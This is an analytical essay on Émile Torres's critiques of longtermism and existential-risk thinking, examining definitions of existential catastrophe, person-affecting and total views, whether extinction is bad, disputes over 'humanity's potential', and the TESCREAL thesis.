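# Émile Torres's critiques of longtermism and existential risk thinking

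## The framework Torres criticises, and how Torres came to reject it

Émile P. Torres is an American philosopher and intellectual historian who mainly studies human extinction. Torres published as Phil Torres until about 2022 and uses the pronoun "they". For roughly the first decade of their career, they worked in the small field that studies existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. They wrote an introduction to the field in 2017, but since 2021 they have been one of the field's best-known critics. They have particularly attacked longtermism, a moral outlook that developed alongside the field at Oxford and within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Torres argues mainly with the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord, Nick Beckstead, Hilary Greaves and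 William MacAskill.

### Longtermism and strong longtermism

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. MacAskill proposed the word in October 2017 for a group of concerns that had no name until then. The usual case for it has three premises: future people matter morally as much as people alive now, there could be a great many of them, and what we do today can change how well their lives go. Many environmentalists who have never heard the word would accept all three premises.

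Strong longtermism makes the further claim that effects on the far future matter most when we judge our most important choices today. MacAskill uses the phrase "a key moral priority" for the weaker view and "the key moral priority" for the strong one. Greaves and MacAskill defend the strong view in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a working paper whose main statements they have changed a good deal since 2019. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, a July 2021 essay for the magazine Current Affairs, Torres quotes them making a claim that the weaker view does not require. Greaves and MacAskill wrote that when we evaluate actions, we can often begin by ignoring every effect in the first hundred or even thousand years, and use short-run effects to break ties.

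The argument from the three premises to that passage usually relies on expected value and the total view. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a town can pay for only one of two projects. A clinic will certainly save 100 lives, so its expected value is 100 lives. Repairs to a dam have a 1 per cent chance of preventing a flood that would kill 20,000 people, so their expected value is 0.01 × 20,000 = 200 lives. Someone who ranks options by expected value would repair the dam, even though there is a 99 per cent chance that the repairs will save nobody.

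On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more wellbeing in total, so adding happy people makes the world better. Suppose an island has 10 inhabitants, each with a wellbeing of 8 on some scale, for a total of 80. Adding 5 people with a wellbeing of 4 each, while leaving everyone else as they were, raises the total to 100. On the total view this is an improvement, even though none of the original ten gained anything and the average fell. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. Leaving the island at 10 inhabitants is therefore no worse, because the other five would never exist and so could not be worse off.

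Together, the two ideas imply that a slight improvement in the odds of a very populous future can outweigh a large and certain benefit now. The calculations Torres often quotes use the same reasoning as the dam and island examples, but with much larger populations.

The total view is the simplest route to longtermism, as the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith says in a passage that Torres quotes in *A harmful idea*, a reply to a critic. But there are other routes. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) assumes for simplicity that a life has the same value whether or not the person exists yet, but he also gives several reasons to prevent existential catastrophe that do not need this assumption. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a shared project that commands some loyalty. An existential catastrophe would end that project or cut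 it short. It would also frustrate strong preferences that people have now, and stop us from passing on what we inherited, which we may have a duty to do. Ord similarly grounds our duties to later generations in what earlier ones did for us.

These routes, though, give only a reason to avoid catastrophe, perhaps a very strong one, without any multiplication that makes it outweigh all other reasons. Bostrom grants that the priority of the task may "vary substantially among different moral theories". Torres goes further and says that longtermism has almost no basis for a contractualist in the style of T. M. Scanlon, who asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject, because people who never come into existence can't reject anything. That seems right about creating more people but too hasty about the rest, since people who *will* exist could surely object to a principle that let us ruin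 the world before they arrived.

### Three definitions of existential risk

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

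Bostrom then listed four kinds of disaster, three of which refer to posthumans, beings that descend from or replace humans and differ radically from them. In a "crunch", human life continues but never develops into posthumanity. In a "shriek", posthumanity arrives in a form that realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things we value. The fourth, the "bang", is sudden extinction, and its definition does not mention posthumans. In *A harmful idea*, Torres sums up the 2002 definition as covering any event that would stop us from creating a posthuman civilisation. This summary is fair to the first three classes but less fair to the bang, because Bostrom counts sudden extinction whether or not humans would have become posthuman.

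The concept's scope widened over the next few years. Torres (2015) notes in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* that by 2008 Bostrom's grid used "transgenerational" in place of "global", so it covered every generation that could come to exist.

The 2013 definition covers threats of the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or of "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The words "premature" and "desirable" are new. An extinction is premature if it comes before technological maturity, which Bostrom describes as a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. A civilisation that dies with the universe, having realised a good part of its potential, is therefore an existential success. Bostrom openly acknowledges that "desirable" makes the concept partly a value judgement. He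 also specifies that "humanity" means Earth-originating intelligent life, not the species *Homo sapiens*. Our species could disappear without catastrophe if it changed into something better, and permanently preventing any such change might itself be a catastrophe.

Technological maturity thus replaced posthumanity in the class definitions. This may have changed little in substance, because a mature civilisation as Bostrom describes it could redesign human biology, settle space and build artificial minds. Torres gives a good example of what the new wording covers, in which humanity lives well, at roughly our present level of technology, for the next 800 million years, until the oceans evaporate. Bostrom would have to classify this as "permanent stagnation", one of his four classes of existential catastrophe, a category that also includes a nuclear war in which everybody starves. Bostrom's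 text supports this reading, since he calls the classes "of comparable seriousness", although he adds that an existential catastrophe is not bad by definition.

Ord's definition is the shortest: a risk that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", meaning the set of possible futures still open to us. It omits technological maturity. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, divides the ways of losing our potential into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, a civilisation "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". Torres's 800 million contented years do not obviously fit any of these categories. Whether they count depends on how much better the lost futures would have been, and the definition leaves that open. Ord does keep Bostrom's wide sense of "humanity". The forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity* discusses a passage in which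 he asks readers to include any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to.

The different definitions of existential catastrophe all require permanence. In the introduction to *The Precipice*, Ord excludes new dark ages, "terrible though they would be", because they fall short of permanent destruction. Even the largest disaster therefore does not count if humanity can recover from it, and this is the source of much of Torres's anger. Longtermists have not agreed on the wording of the definition. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves compares definitions based on loss of potential with definitions based on loss of expected value.

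### From introduction to critique

Torres first took part in this discussion as an insider, writing the 2015 article on Bostrom's definition and *The End* (2016), a book on religious and scientific ideas of the apocalypse. *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing: An Introduction to Existential Risks* followed in October 2017. It surveys the main threats and gives special attention to "agential risk", the part that people and groups might play in causing a catastrophe. Torres later described the book as a defence of longtermism's general idea.

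Torres broke with longtermism around 2019. In 2021 they argued against it for a general audience in two essays, one in Current Affairs in July and *Against longtermism* in Aeon in October. They had meanwhile begun a doctorate in Hannover, and the thesis became *Human Extinction* (2023), which traces how people have thought about the end of the species and classifies views on whether it would be bad. In 2024 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru published a paper on TESCREAL, their acronym for longtermism and six related ideologies. By 2026 Torres was also criticising longtermism in a newsletter.

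Torres gives their reasons most fully in an essay for the New Statesman. They grew up in a religious community that expected the Rapture any day, and had lost their faith by the early 2000s. A few years later they found in longtermism a scientific-looking answer to the same questions about where humanity is going, along with a secular paradise. (Nobody used the word then; Torres applies it to the earlier writing on posthumans and existential risk.) On this account, they changed their mind after studying utopian movements that turned violent. Torres saw in those movements a vision of a future with infinite or astronomical value and a habit of reasoning that the end justifies the means, and then recognised both in longtermism.

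This argument from historical analogy concerns what believers might do and does not show that their beliefs are false. A reader could accept Torres's warning and still think Bostrom's arithmetic is correct. Torres also argues that the arithmetic rests on a mistake about the value of people who do not exist. The two arguments are independent, so rebutting one does not rebut the other.

### The thesis and its target

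Torres argues that longtermism is dangerous because it puts the fulfilment of humanity's potential above everything else. On this view, the suffering and death of people alive now count for almost nothing against trillions of years, and powerful people who took the idea literally could let terrible things happen, or do them. In the Aeon essay Torres calls it "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". Torres does support caring about the future, holding that people count equally whenever they live and that climate change alone will harm some 400 generations to come. "Care about the long term," they write in the Current Affairs essay, "but don't be a longtermist." Torres distinguishes people who will exist from people who merely could. If there are people in 5,000 years, they should not have to deal with our nuclear waste, but Torres does not think this obliges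 us to bring vast numbers of digital people into being.

The main charges, across the essays and the later work, are these:

- Longtermists treat the failure of possible people to come into existence as a loss on a par with the death of actual people.
- They fill "humanity's potential" with one particular programme of posthumans, space settlement and maximal productivity.
- Their cosmic perspective shrinks climate change, global poverty and even the Holocaust to trivialities.
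- Stakes of that size could excuse almost any means, including preemptive war and mass surveillance.
- Beckstead's reasoning favours saving lives in rich countries over saving lives in poor ones, an implication that Torres links to white supremacy.
- The outlook tells the very rich what they want to hear, and has gained influence among them for that reason.
- A belief that advanced AI will bring either paradise or extinction has helped to drive the race to build it.
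- People in the movement have little tolerance for dissent.

Avital Balwit, then a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, objected that Torres never clearly defines longtermism and misses how much longtermists differ among themselves. Torres answered in *A harmful idea* that the target was specific all along: the longtermism of Bostrom's writings and of recent publications by Ord, Greaves and MacAskill. They add that they are criticising positions and not persons, so that it makes no difference whether Bostrom personally is a consequentialist, someone who judges acts only by their outcomes. (Balwit says he is not.)

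The essays support this up to a point. In a sentence from Aeon that Balwit quotes, Torres writes of longtermism "as proposed by Bostrom and Beckstead", and in the Current Affairs essay they acknowledge that some longtermists want constraints on what we may do for the far future. Elsewhere Torres drops the qualification and writes that "longtermists" find it "obvious" that far-future people should come before the billion poorest people alive. It would be careless to conclude that Torres condemns everyone who uses the word, but such passages encourage that reading.

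Torres is not consistent about the word either. In the reply to Balwit, they say they would call themselves a "longtermist", though not of Bostrom's sort, but later explain why they are not one. The first statement makes sense under the weak definition and the second under the strong one. Torres thinks that future people matter as much as we do, that we should make sacrifices for them, and that the world needs far more long-term thinking. They therefore seem to qualify as a longtermist under MacAskill's minimal definition.

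## Whether human extinction is bad because of people who would never be born

Strong longtermists count it as a loss when people who could have lived never do. Torres thinks this is a mistake, for reasons that come from a longer inquiry into what would be bad about humanity dying out. Torres presents this inquiry mainly in *Human Extinction* (2023), which covers the history of the idea of human extinction and then its ethics. Two journal articles by Torres in 2025 apply the book's main ideas.

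### How extinction became thinkable

Torres tells the history of thinking about human extinction as a series of "existential moods", meaning what people in a given period broadly believe about whether humanity could die out, what might cause it and how soon it could happen. In *The Bright Side of Extinction*, a 2023 Truthdig essay, Torres uses the term for the present feeling among the public and many scholars that things are bad and getting worse.

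For most of Western history, people thought extinction was impossible. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, gives two reasons. The first is that until the early 1800s most people accepted the Great Chain of Being, the belief that nature was a complete series of kinds and that none could go missing because God's creation was perfect. Georges Cuvier and other naturalists disproved this by showing that species had died out. The second is that Christians expected believers to live on in heaven after the world ended, so they thought humanity could not simply disappear. People began to take the idea of extinction seriously only when Christianity declined among the educated in the nineteenth century.

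This would explain why philosophers wrote so little about the ethics of extinction until recently, though it doesn't show which of them are right. Torres writes in the Truthdig essay that longtermists are historical outliers, since most philosophers who discussed extinction over the past two centuries held a very different view. That may be true if the longtermist view has to include planet-sized computers full of digital people. But Torres's own survey includes Henry Sidgwick, Günther Anders and Hans Jonas, who all thought that the absence of humanity would itself be a grave loss.

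### Three views of what makes extinction bad

Torres separates Going Extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from Being Extinct, the state in which humans no longer exist. The distinction resembles the one between dying and being dead. A person may dread a painful death without minding the thought of no longer existing, or may dread both.

Nearly everyone, including most people who would like humanity to die out, accepts that extinction would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls this the consensus view. People disagree about what, if anything, to add to it.

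On an equivalence view, the badness of extinction is just the badness of Going Extinct, so extinction poses no moral problem of its own. A war that killed everyone would be the worst possible war because it would have the most victims. The philosopher Jan Narveson, who held such a view, saw nothing bad in everybody freely deciding not to have children, and concluded that we have no duty to keep the species going.

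People who hold a further-loss view think that Being Extinct is also bad. Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, had no objection to one person's celibacy but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". On his view, this refusal would be terrible even if nobody suffered, because of the happiness that would never exist.

Pro-extinctionists think that Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist. David Benatar, a South African philosopher, argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses out. On this view, an empty world has an advantage and no drawback. Benatar still accepts the consensus view and rejects any "killing-extinction". He would allow humanity to end only through people choosing not to have children. Torres finds that almost no pro-extinctionist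 has recommended murdering everyone.

Derek Parfit's comparison in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shows how far apart these views are. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. If 8 billion people were alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill 80 million more. If only deaths count, and each counts the same, the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times as great as the difference between the two wars. Most people think the first difference is greater, according to a 2019 psychology study that Torres cites. Parfit thought the second was much greater, because extinction would also destroy everything that the survivors' descendants would have had.

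Torres draws this as a graph, with deaths along the bottom and badness up the side. Badness rises steadily as far as 8 billion deaths on both views. On an equivalence view it then levels off, because the empty centuries that follow make nothing worse. On a further-loss view it jumps at the last death, by however much the lost future was worth. (Pro-extinctionists would draw a drop.)

Parfit can be right even if the jump is not astronomical. The last step involves 80 million deaths plus the further loss, so it is the bigger step if that loss is equivalent to more than 7.84 billion deaths. If the population of survivors would have stayed at 80 million, with each person living 80 years, there would have been a million births a year. If a happy life that never begins also counts as much as a death, the loss would exceed 7.84 billion deaths after 7,840 years. Parfit's conclusion therefore doesn't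 depend on space colonies, but this argument for it assumes that people who are never born count for something.

### Extinction by artificial superintelligence

In the bioethics article, Torres applies this scheme to artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI that far outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task. Torres is sceptical that an ASI would kill everyone, and assumes it only to examine what would follow. Because equivalence theorists care about how extinction happens, Torres considers different ways an ASI could cause it.

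In the gentlest version, the ASI uses good arguments, without coercion, to persuade everyone that Benatar is right, and the species dies out over 120 years. An equivalence theorist would presumably have no objection. A further-loss theorist would still see an enormous tragedy, and most pro-extinctionists would be pleased. If the ASI attacked with drones or pathogens instead, nearly everyone would condemn it, though for different reasons. Many further-loss theorists would consider the lost future far worse than the killing, while pro-extinctionists would say that things improved once the last person was dead.

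Equivalence theorists disagree about how bad it would be if everyone were killed instantly and painlessly. Those who agree with Epicurus that death does not harm the person who dies would find little to object to. Others, who think death harms people even when they feel nothing, would call such an extinction a catastrophe.

An equivalence theorist can also have very strong reasons to prevent extinction. It would involve more than 8 billion deaths, a scale no one can imagine. Torres's "no-ordinary-catastrophe thesis" adds that the last people might suffer in ways that the victims of other disasters do not. For example, they could not comfort each other, as people do in hard times, by saying that it isn't the end of the world. This suffering would make Going Extinct worse, but the thesis gives no weight to Being Extinct.

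In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) objects that Torres declares the existing literature inadequate without reviewing it properly, and that Torres's article relies on an imagined ASI rather than on evidence about real threats. He also finds little new in the conclusion that murdering everyone would be extremely bad. The objection about evidence seems to miss the purpose of the examples, which is to distinguish moral views. They could do this even if nobody ever built an ASI. But the article does mostly classify positions, and it does little to decide between them.

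### Whether Being Extinct harms anyone

For an argument that the equivalence view is correct, we have to look at what Torres writes about people who are never born. It comes down to this:

1. Not being born harms no one, because there is nobody to harm.
2. What harms no one is not bad.
3. So Being Extinct is not bad.

According to Torres, some equivalence theorists argue that nobody would be around to suffer from humanity's absence. Torres makes a similar argument of their own in *A harmful idea*, that people who don't exist can't bleed, starve or regret anything.

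If Being Extinct harms nobody because nobody would be around to suffer from it, then death doesn't harm the dead either, and most of us think it does. Torres needs the narrower claim that a dead person once existed and so could lose something, whereas a merely possible person loses nothing. The conclusion also needs a premise that Being Extinct harms nobody else. It might harm the dead, whose work would come to nothing, or the living, who care about what happens after them.

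Torres defends the first premise with the example of "Jack", who could have been born two decades ago but never will be, because the egg and sperm that would have made him are gone. Nobody mourns Jack. Yet if a life has the same value whether or not the person exists, his absence is as bad as your best friend's death, apart from the grief of those left behind. Torres finds this absurd, as most people probably would. But the example shows only that Jack matters much less than the friend, and the equivalence view requires that he not matter at all. Suppose a life that never begins counts for a hundredth of a death. If Parfit's survivors would have rebuilt a population of 8 billion, with 100 million births a year, the loss of those births would still outweigh 7.84 billion deaths within 8,000 years.

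The trolley case in *A harmful idea* is a better test. In the usual version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and you can divert it onto a track with one person on it. Many people would divert it. In Torres's version, the track ahead is empty, but if the trolley stays on it, five possible people will never be born, for complicated causal reasons. Torres infers that Nick Beckstead would still divert the trolley and kill the one person.

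Anyone who would divert the trolley in the usual case can't refuse here just because killing is wrong. Their reason must be that the five in this case would never be born, rather than die. But refusing only commits them to the view that five people never being born is less bad than one person dying. If the side track held a parked bicycle instead of a person, the answer would be much less obvious. Torres would have to say that the five give us no reason to divert the trolley even then.

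In *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism*, Balwit (2021) argues against Torres with a case in which everyone on Earth discovers that they are sterile. This is the case that comes closest to isolating Being Extinct. People who wanted children would suffer, but Balwit thinks there would be some additional badness, because nobody would be left to hear music or laugh at a joke. Torres answers "No, there wouldn't", and asks whether we should also cry for all the other people who could have existed and never will.

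That answer addresses the people who would never be born, but Balwit's description is at least as much about a world without music or laughter. Torres is moved by this too, writing in the Truthdig essay that the thought of the universe without us "hits me in the gut as a great tragedy".

### Two problems for person-affecting views

The first two steps of Torres's argument amount to a person-affecting view. *A harmful idea* shows the view's appeal with two cases. Joey hides a bomb in Manhattan that will kill a million people in 1,000 years. Suzy invents something that will prevent a million people from being born in 1,000 years. Torres thinks Joey's act is far worse, even if the same amount of happiness is at stake, because Joey will have victims.

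Parfit's non-identity problem makes it hard to say who is harmed in more realistic cases. Suppose a government chooses cheap coal over clean energy. The choice affects who meets whom and when they conceive, so after a few generations almost nobody alive would have existed under the other policy. A woman born into the hotter world, with a hard life that is still worth living, can't say that clean energy would have been better for her, since she would never have been born. If the hotter world is worse for nobody, a person-affecting view implies that it is not worse. This is especially awkward for Torres, who wants to say that our emissions will harm hundreds of generations. Someone who accepts the total view can still call the hotter world worse because it contains less wellbeing.

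Torres could reply that we can harm people without making them worse off than they would have been. If our nuclear waste gives someone cancer in 5,000 years, we have harmed that person, even if they would not have existed had we acted differently. This reply is plausible for cancer, but it does not help when the later people have good lives that are only less good than the lives other people would have had.

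Alternatively, Torres could compare whoever lives in the hotter world with whoever would have lived in the cooler one. This gives the right answer when both worlds have the same number of people, but it complicates the claim that adding people is neutral. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a wellbeing of 8, or a different child with a wellbeing of 4. If having no child were exactly as good as having either child, having the first child would be exactly as good as having the second, which is plainly false. Torres would have to say that existence and non-existence can't be ranked, so that Being Extinct is neither better nor worse than a good future, nor equal to it.

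The second problem concerns miserable lives. If a couple know that any child they conceive will live for a few years in agony and then die, it would clearly be bad to have the child. But if missing out on a happy life harms no one because there is no better-off version of the person for comparison, it is hard to see how being born into agony could harm anyone either.

The natural reply is that the miserable child would exist and have a complaint, while the happy child who never exists has none. Many people find this convincing, but it has a consequence Torres does not want. Any realistic future will contain some miserable people. If their suffering counts against that future and everyone else's happiness does not count in its favour, an empty world looks better, which is the pro-extinctionist's conclusion. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*,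 points out that billions of people will die, many of them horribly and too soon, if humanity survives.

Torres could block this step by saying that happy lives can outweigh miserable ones within a future but give us no reason to bring that future about. That position is coherent, but holding it means accepting that the happiness of people who would never have missed it counts for something. In *A harmful idea*, Torres says they are well aware of the problems with person-affecting views and would be happy to discuss them, but they don't do so there.

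### Losses that do not depend on the number of lives

A critic of the total view can still regret Being Extinct. The philosopher Johann Frick holds that humanity has "final value", or value for its own sake, and that we can cherish such a thing without wanting more of it. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, compares humanity to the Great Sphinx of Giza, which we can preserve without building another. She adds that humanity is more like a forest, since its members die and others have to replace them. So Frick's view requires new people, but only enough to sustain humanity, and it doesn't support filling the galaxy.

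Other philosophers appeal to unfinished projects. Jonathan Bennett suggested that we might have a duty to finish humanity's important business, and proposed examples include a complete science and world peace. Anders thought that extinction would be a "second death" for everyone who had already died, because nobody would remember them. Jonas argued that humans are the only creatures we know of that can take moral responsibility, so morality would vanish from the physical world if we did. He concluded that we must not act in ways that destroy the future possibility of such life. Because this duty doesn't come from adding up the value of future lives, it is no stronger if there could be a trillion people than if there could be a million.

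These views have their own difficulties. A project gives us no reason to continue once we have finished it. If humanity's survival is valuable in itself, we may have some reason to prolong it even when everyone's life is wretched, a case that Finneron-Burns calls "Hell on Earth". Frick answers that we have reason to ensure that humanity flourishes, not merely that it survives. James Fanciullo argues that such views inevitably face conflicts involving the additional value they give to humanity.

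But the cases of Jack and the trolley, and Torres's reply about sterility, don't answer Frick and Jonas. Those cases concern what we owe possible people, whereas Frick and Jonas reject the second premise, that only what harms someone can be bad. Torres does have an answer on unfinished business, according to Mantella in *La dictadura del futuro*. Torres would be sorry if we died out before science had completed its picture of reality, but regards this as a preference and not a moral judgement. Bennett could reasonably ask why it isn't a moral judgement.

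### What Torres believes

According to the publisher's description of *Human Extinction*, Torres argues that extinction would be very bad in most circumstances, "although the outcome might be, on balance, good". This description could suggest that Torres is a pro-extinctionist.

Mantella instead reads the same book as the work of an equivalence theorist with a person-affecting view. He calls it the main study of the subject in recent years, detailed and well written, and uses its classification to question whether extinction is the worst of all evils. But he misstates the equivalence view when he writes that, for Torres, the tragedy would be exactly the same if 90 or 100 per cent of humanity died. With 8 billion people alive, the second case would involve 800 million more deaths, which the equivalence view also counts as bad. Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a prominent writer on existential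 risk, praised *Human Extinction* in an endorsement as a "comprehensive survey and critique".

Torres states their view most clearly in the bioethics article, where they write that they are "not a pro-extinctionist" but an equivalence theorist "with some qualifications". They have some sympathy with three arguments for pro-extinctionism: that life is inherently bad, that the world happens to be very bad, and that humans are destroying the rest of nature. They also think suffering counts for more than happiness, and are sympathetic to some further-loss views, including one they call "humanism". Nobody can consistently hold all of these views, because an equivalence theorist gives Being Extinct no weight in either direction. Torres seems to think the equivalence view is probably, but not certainly, right.

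The carelessly worded abstract of the medical ethics article seems to contradict this, but it is not evidence that Torres had changed their mind. It lists as a key concept that extinction-causing catastrophes are "different in kind, not just degree" from others. A month earlier, in the bioethics article, Torres had written that equivalence theorists "like me" see only a difference of degree. In the body of the medical ethics article, Torres presents the difference in kind as Parfit's side of "a fundamental disagreement" and sets out the opposing view beside it.

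Whatever sympathy Torres has for pro-extinctionism does not extend to violence. In the 2023 Truthdig essay they called killing everyone "an unspeakable evil".

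## What longtermists mean by humanity's potential

Torres doubts that an empty world would be a loss, and also objects to Bostrom and Ord's account of what would be lost. Bostrom and Ord define existential risk to include the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction, so what counts as an existential risk depends on what that potential is. In the Aeon essay, Torres finds three things in it: transhumanism, the project of using technology to turn humans into posthumans; the settlement of space; and a moral view close to total utilitarianism, on which we should bring about as much wellbeing as possible.

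Torres gives a longer and angrier list in the Current Affairs essay, where our potential involves subjugating nature, maximising economic productivity, replacing humanity with a "superior" posthuman species, colonising the universe and filling it with happy beings who live in computer simulations. Torres adds that longtermists believe each of us has a moral obligation to strive for all this.

### The passages in Bostrom and Ord

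On transhumanism, Torres relies mainly on one sentence each from Bostrom and Ord. Bostrom wrote that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". Ord wrote that "forever preserving humanity as it is now may also squander our legacy", giving up the greater part of our potential.

The evidence on space is clearer. In the last chapter of *The Precipice*, Ord sketches a galactic civilisation that could last for trillions of years, and he means such sketches as a lower bound on humanity's potential. A review in The New York Review of Books quotes his hope that our descendants will explore "possible experiences and modes of thought beyond our present understanding". Bostrom has estimated that the universe could hold 10⁵⁸ simulated people. Estimates like this are relevant to the third part of Torres's claim, because a bigger population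 is better only if adding happy people makes the world better.

Both sentences on transhumanism contain the word "may", and both are about permanently losing an option, so Balwit reads them as a defence of later generations' freedom to choose. This reading is correct but incomplete, because losing an option is a catastrophe only if the option was probably worth a great deal. Permanently losing the ability to bring back smallpox, for example, would not be a catastrophe. Bostrom and Ord are therefore not neutral about becoming posthuman. They think it could well be much of the best the future has to offer, which is a much weaker claim than that everyone must work towards it.

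### Eight hundred million good years

In Torres's example, contented people live at roughly today's level of technology until the oceans evaporate in 800 million years. With a steady population of 8 billion and lives of 80 years, 100 million people would be born each year, or 8 × 10¹⁶ in all. That is nearly 700,000 times as many people as have been born so far.

Under Bostrom's 2013 definition, their history could count as an existential catastrophe in two ways. If they permanently lost the ability to develop further, the catastrophe was the permanent stagnation that began at that point. If they never lost it, the catastrophe comes when they die out before reaching technological maturity.

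Bostrom also proposed a rule called maxipok, which Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* sets out. Under maxipok, anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", defined as any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Torres's 800 million years would not count as an OK outcome, so someone who followed only this rule would have no reason to prefer them to a nuclear war next week in which everybody starves. Bostrom offers maxipok only as a rule of thumb, and this case is a good reason not to treat it as more than that.

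If 10⁵⁸ people could have lived, the 8 × 10¹⁶ in Torres's case are less than one part in 10⁴¹ of the total. On the total view, dying out in 800 million years would therefore forgo almost as much wellbeing as dying out next week. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, define an existential catastrophe as premature extinction or another irreversible outcome that is "similarly bad". Torres's case easily meets this definition on the total view with Bostrom's numbers. But someone who agreed with Jonas that what matters is the continued existence of morally responsible beings would say that these people had kept nearly everything of importance, and would have little reason to call the end premature.

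Torres gives a second version in *A harmful idea*, in which people decide not to create more advanced technology because it is too dangerous. They live in friendly green communities, own kittens and watch sunsets for the rest of Earth's history. Torres says that this too would count as an existential catastrophe, which seems correct under Bostrom's definition, since it depends on what humanity loses and makes no exception for losses that people choose. Bostrom accepted something close to this in 2002, when he wrote that a failure to develop technological civilisation would itself be an existential disaster, given how he had defined the term.

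Choice matters much more under Ord's definition, because an option that people decline remains open as long as they could change their minds. If every generation in the green communities could restart the research but preferred not to, humanity's potential would be unused but intact. It would be lost only when there was no longer time to develop a way to escape the dying Earth. But 800 million years is about 32 million generations, and the first can't consent for the rest. If it freely chose to destroy the knowledge needed to go back, later generations would have no choice. Ord could reasonably call that a catastrophe, provided the futures it ruled out were much better than the one that remained.

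### Balwit's reply and the long reflection

According to Balwit, "potential" means first the people who could exist and have good lives. Balwit also says that longtermists agree much more about what to avoid than about what to achieve, and that they want future people to decide for themselves what to become, citing Ord's idea of a "long reflection" as evidence. Ord thinks humanity should first reduce existential risk to a low and stable level, and then work out what the best kind of future would be. Humanity might never reach complete agreement, but it could at least work out how much agreement would be enough.

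Torres calls the long reflection one of the silliest ideas they have come across, without giving a reason. An obvious one is that billions of people with competing interests would have to hold off on irreversible projects, perhaps for centuries. Balwit concedes that the long reflection is idealised and may never happen. The proposal is still good evidence of what Ord wants, because someone who already knew that we must become digital posthumans would not need a long reflection, except perhaps to persuade everyone else.

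The reply works less well for Bostrom. Balwit says some longtermists might see our potential as fulfilled by a flourishing humanity that stays embodied and lives on Earth for the next billion years. Unless those people also reached technological maturity, this is Torres's test case with an extra 200 million years, and it is a catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. A defender of Bostrom could answer that maturity is only a set of capabilities, which people could acquire and then leave unused. But the green communities would first have to build the dangerous technology, which is what they wanted to avoid.

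Another employee of the Future of Humanity Institute replied that Torres was really criticising a particular technological utopianism, which some early and well-known longtermists had overemphasised. MacAskill's definition of longtermism doesn't specify how best to improve the long-run future. The employee illustrated how little longtermism itself assumes by imagining someone who cares only that exactly one jar of Marmite exists. That person could still agree that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most, because the far future contains many more years in which the number of jars could be right or wrong.

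This is a good defence of longtermism as MacAskill defines it, and Torres's list in Current Affairs doesn't describe everyone who accepts that definition. But the defence doesn't explain what "potential" means. The Marmite enthusiast and Bostrom would disagree about nearly every case of existential catastrophe, so people who want to prevent such catastrophes have to say what potential consists of. The critic also grants that, of the three parts, total utilitarianism has the best claim to being essential. Among Torres's targets, the charge fits Bostrom well and Ord partly. It fits the wider movement only to the extent that its members have adopted the same view.

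### TESCREAL

Since 2023 Torres has argued that this picture also explains why companies are trying to build superintelligent AI. Torres and Gebru argued this at length in their 2024 paper on TESCREAL. The acronym covers transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and four less familiar movements, which Ozy Brennan explains in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Extropians want to settle space and create many kinds of posthuman mind, and cosmists want nearly the same. Singularitarians expect humans to build a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists, in this sense, belong to a community founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that tries to improve how people form beliefs and make decisions.

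Gebru and Torres argue that the seven ideologies belong together, sharing ideas and many of the same founders, and that they grew out of twentieth-century eugenics. Transhumanism does have a link to eugenics, since Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was later president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But bad origins don't make an idea bad, and medicine has a dark past too, as Balwit pointed out in 2021. The worst eugenicists sterilised and killed people against their will, whereas transhumanists generally want enhancement to be voluntary.

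*Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres 2025) makes a better argument, based on transhumanism's aims rather than its ancestry. Eugenicists wanted certain human groups to dominate the rest, and transhumanists, Torres says, want a new species to take over. That would be troubling if only a few people could join the new species, but the comparison would lose much of its force if anyone could.

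Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, traces the race to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) to early transhumanists, who thought they needed genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to create a posthuman civilisation but soon realised that these technologies could destroy the world. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed moratoria on whole fields of research. For Bostrom and Yudkowsky this would have meant giving up the posthuman future too, so they and others studied how to develop the technologies without causing a disaster. They came to see ASI as the most important technology because it might solve every other problem and was also the most likely to kill us.

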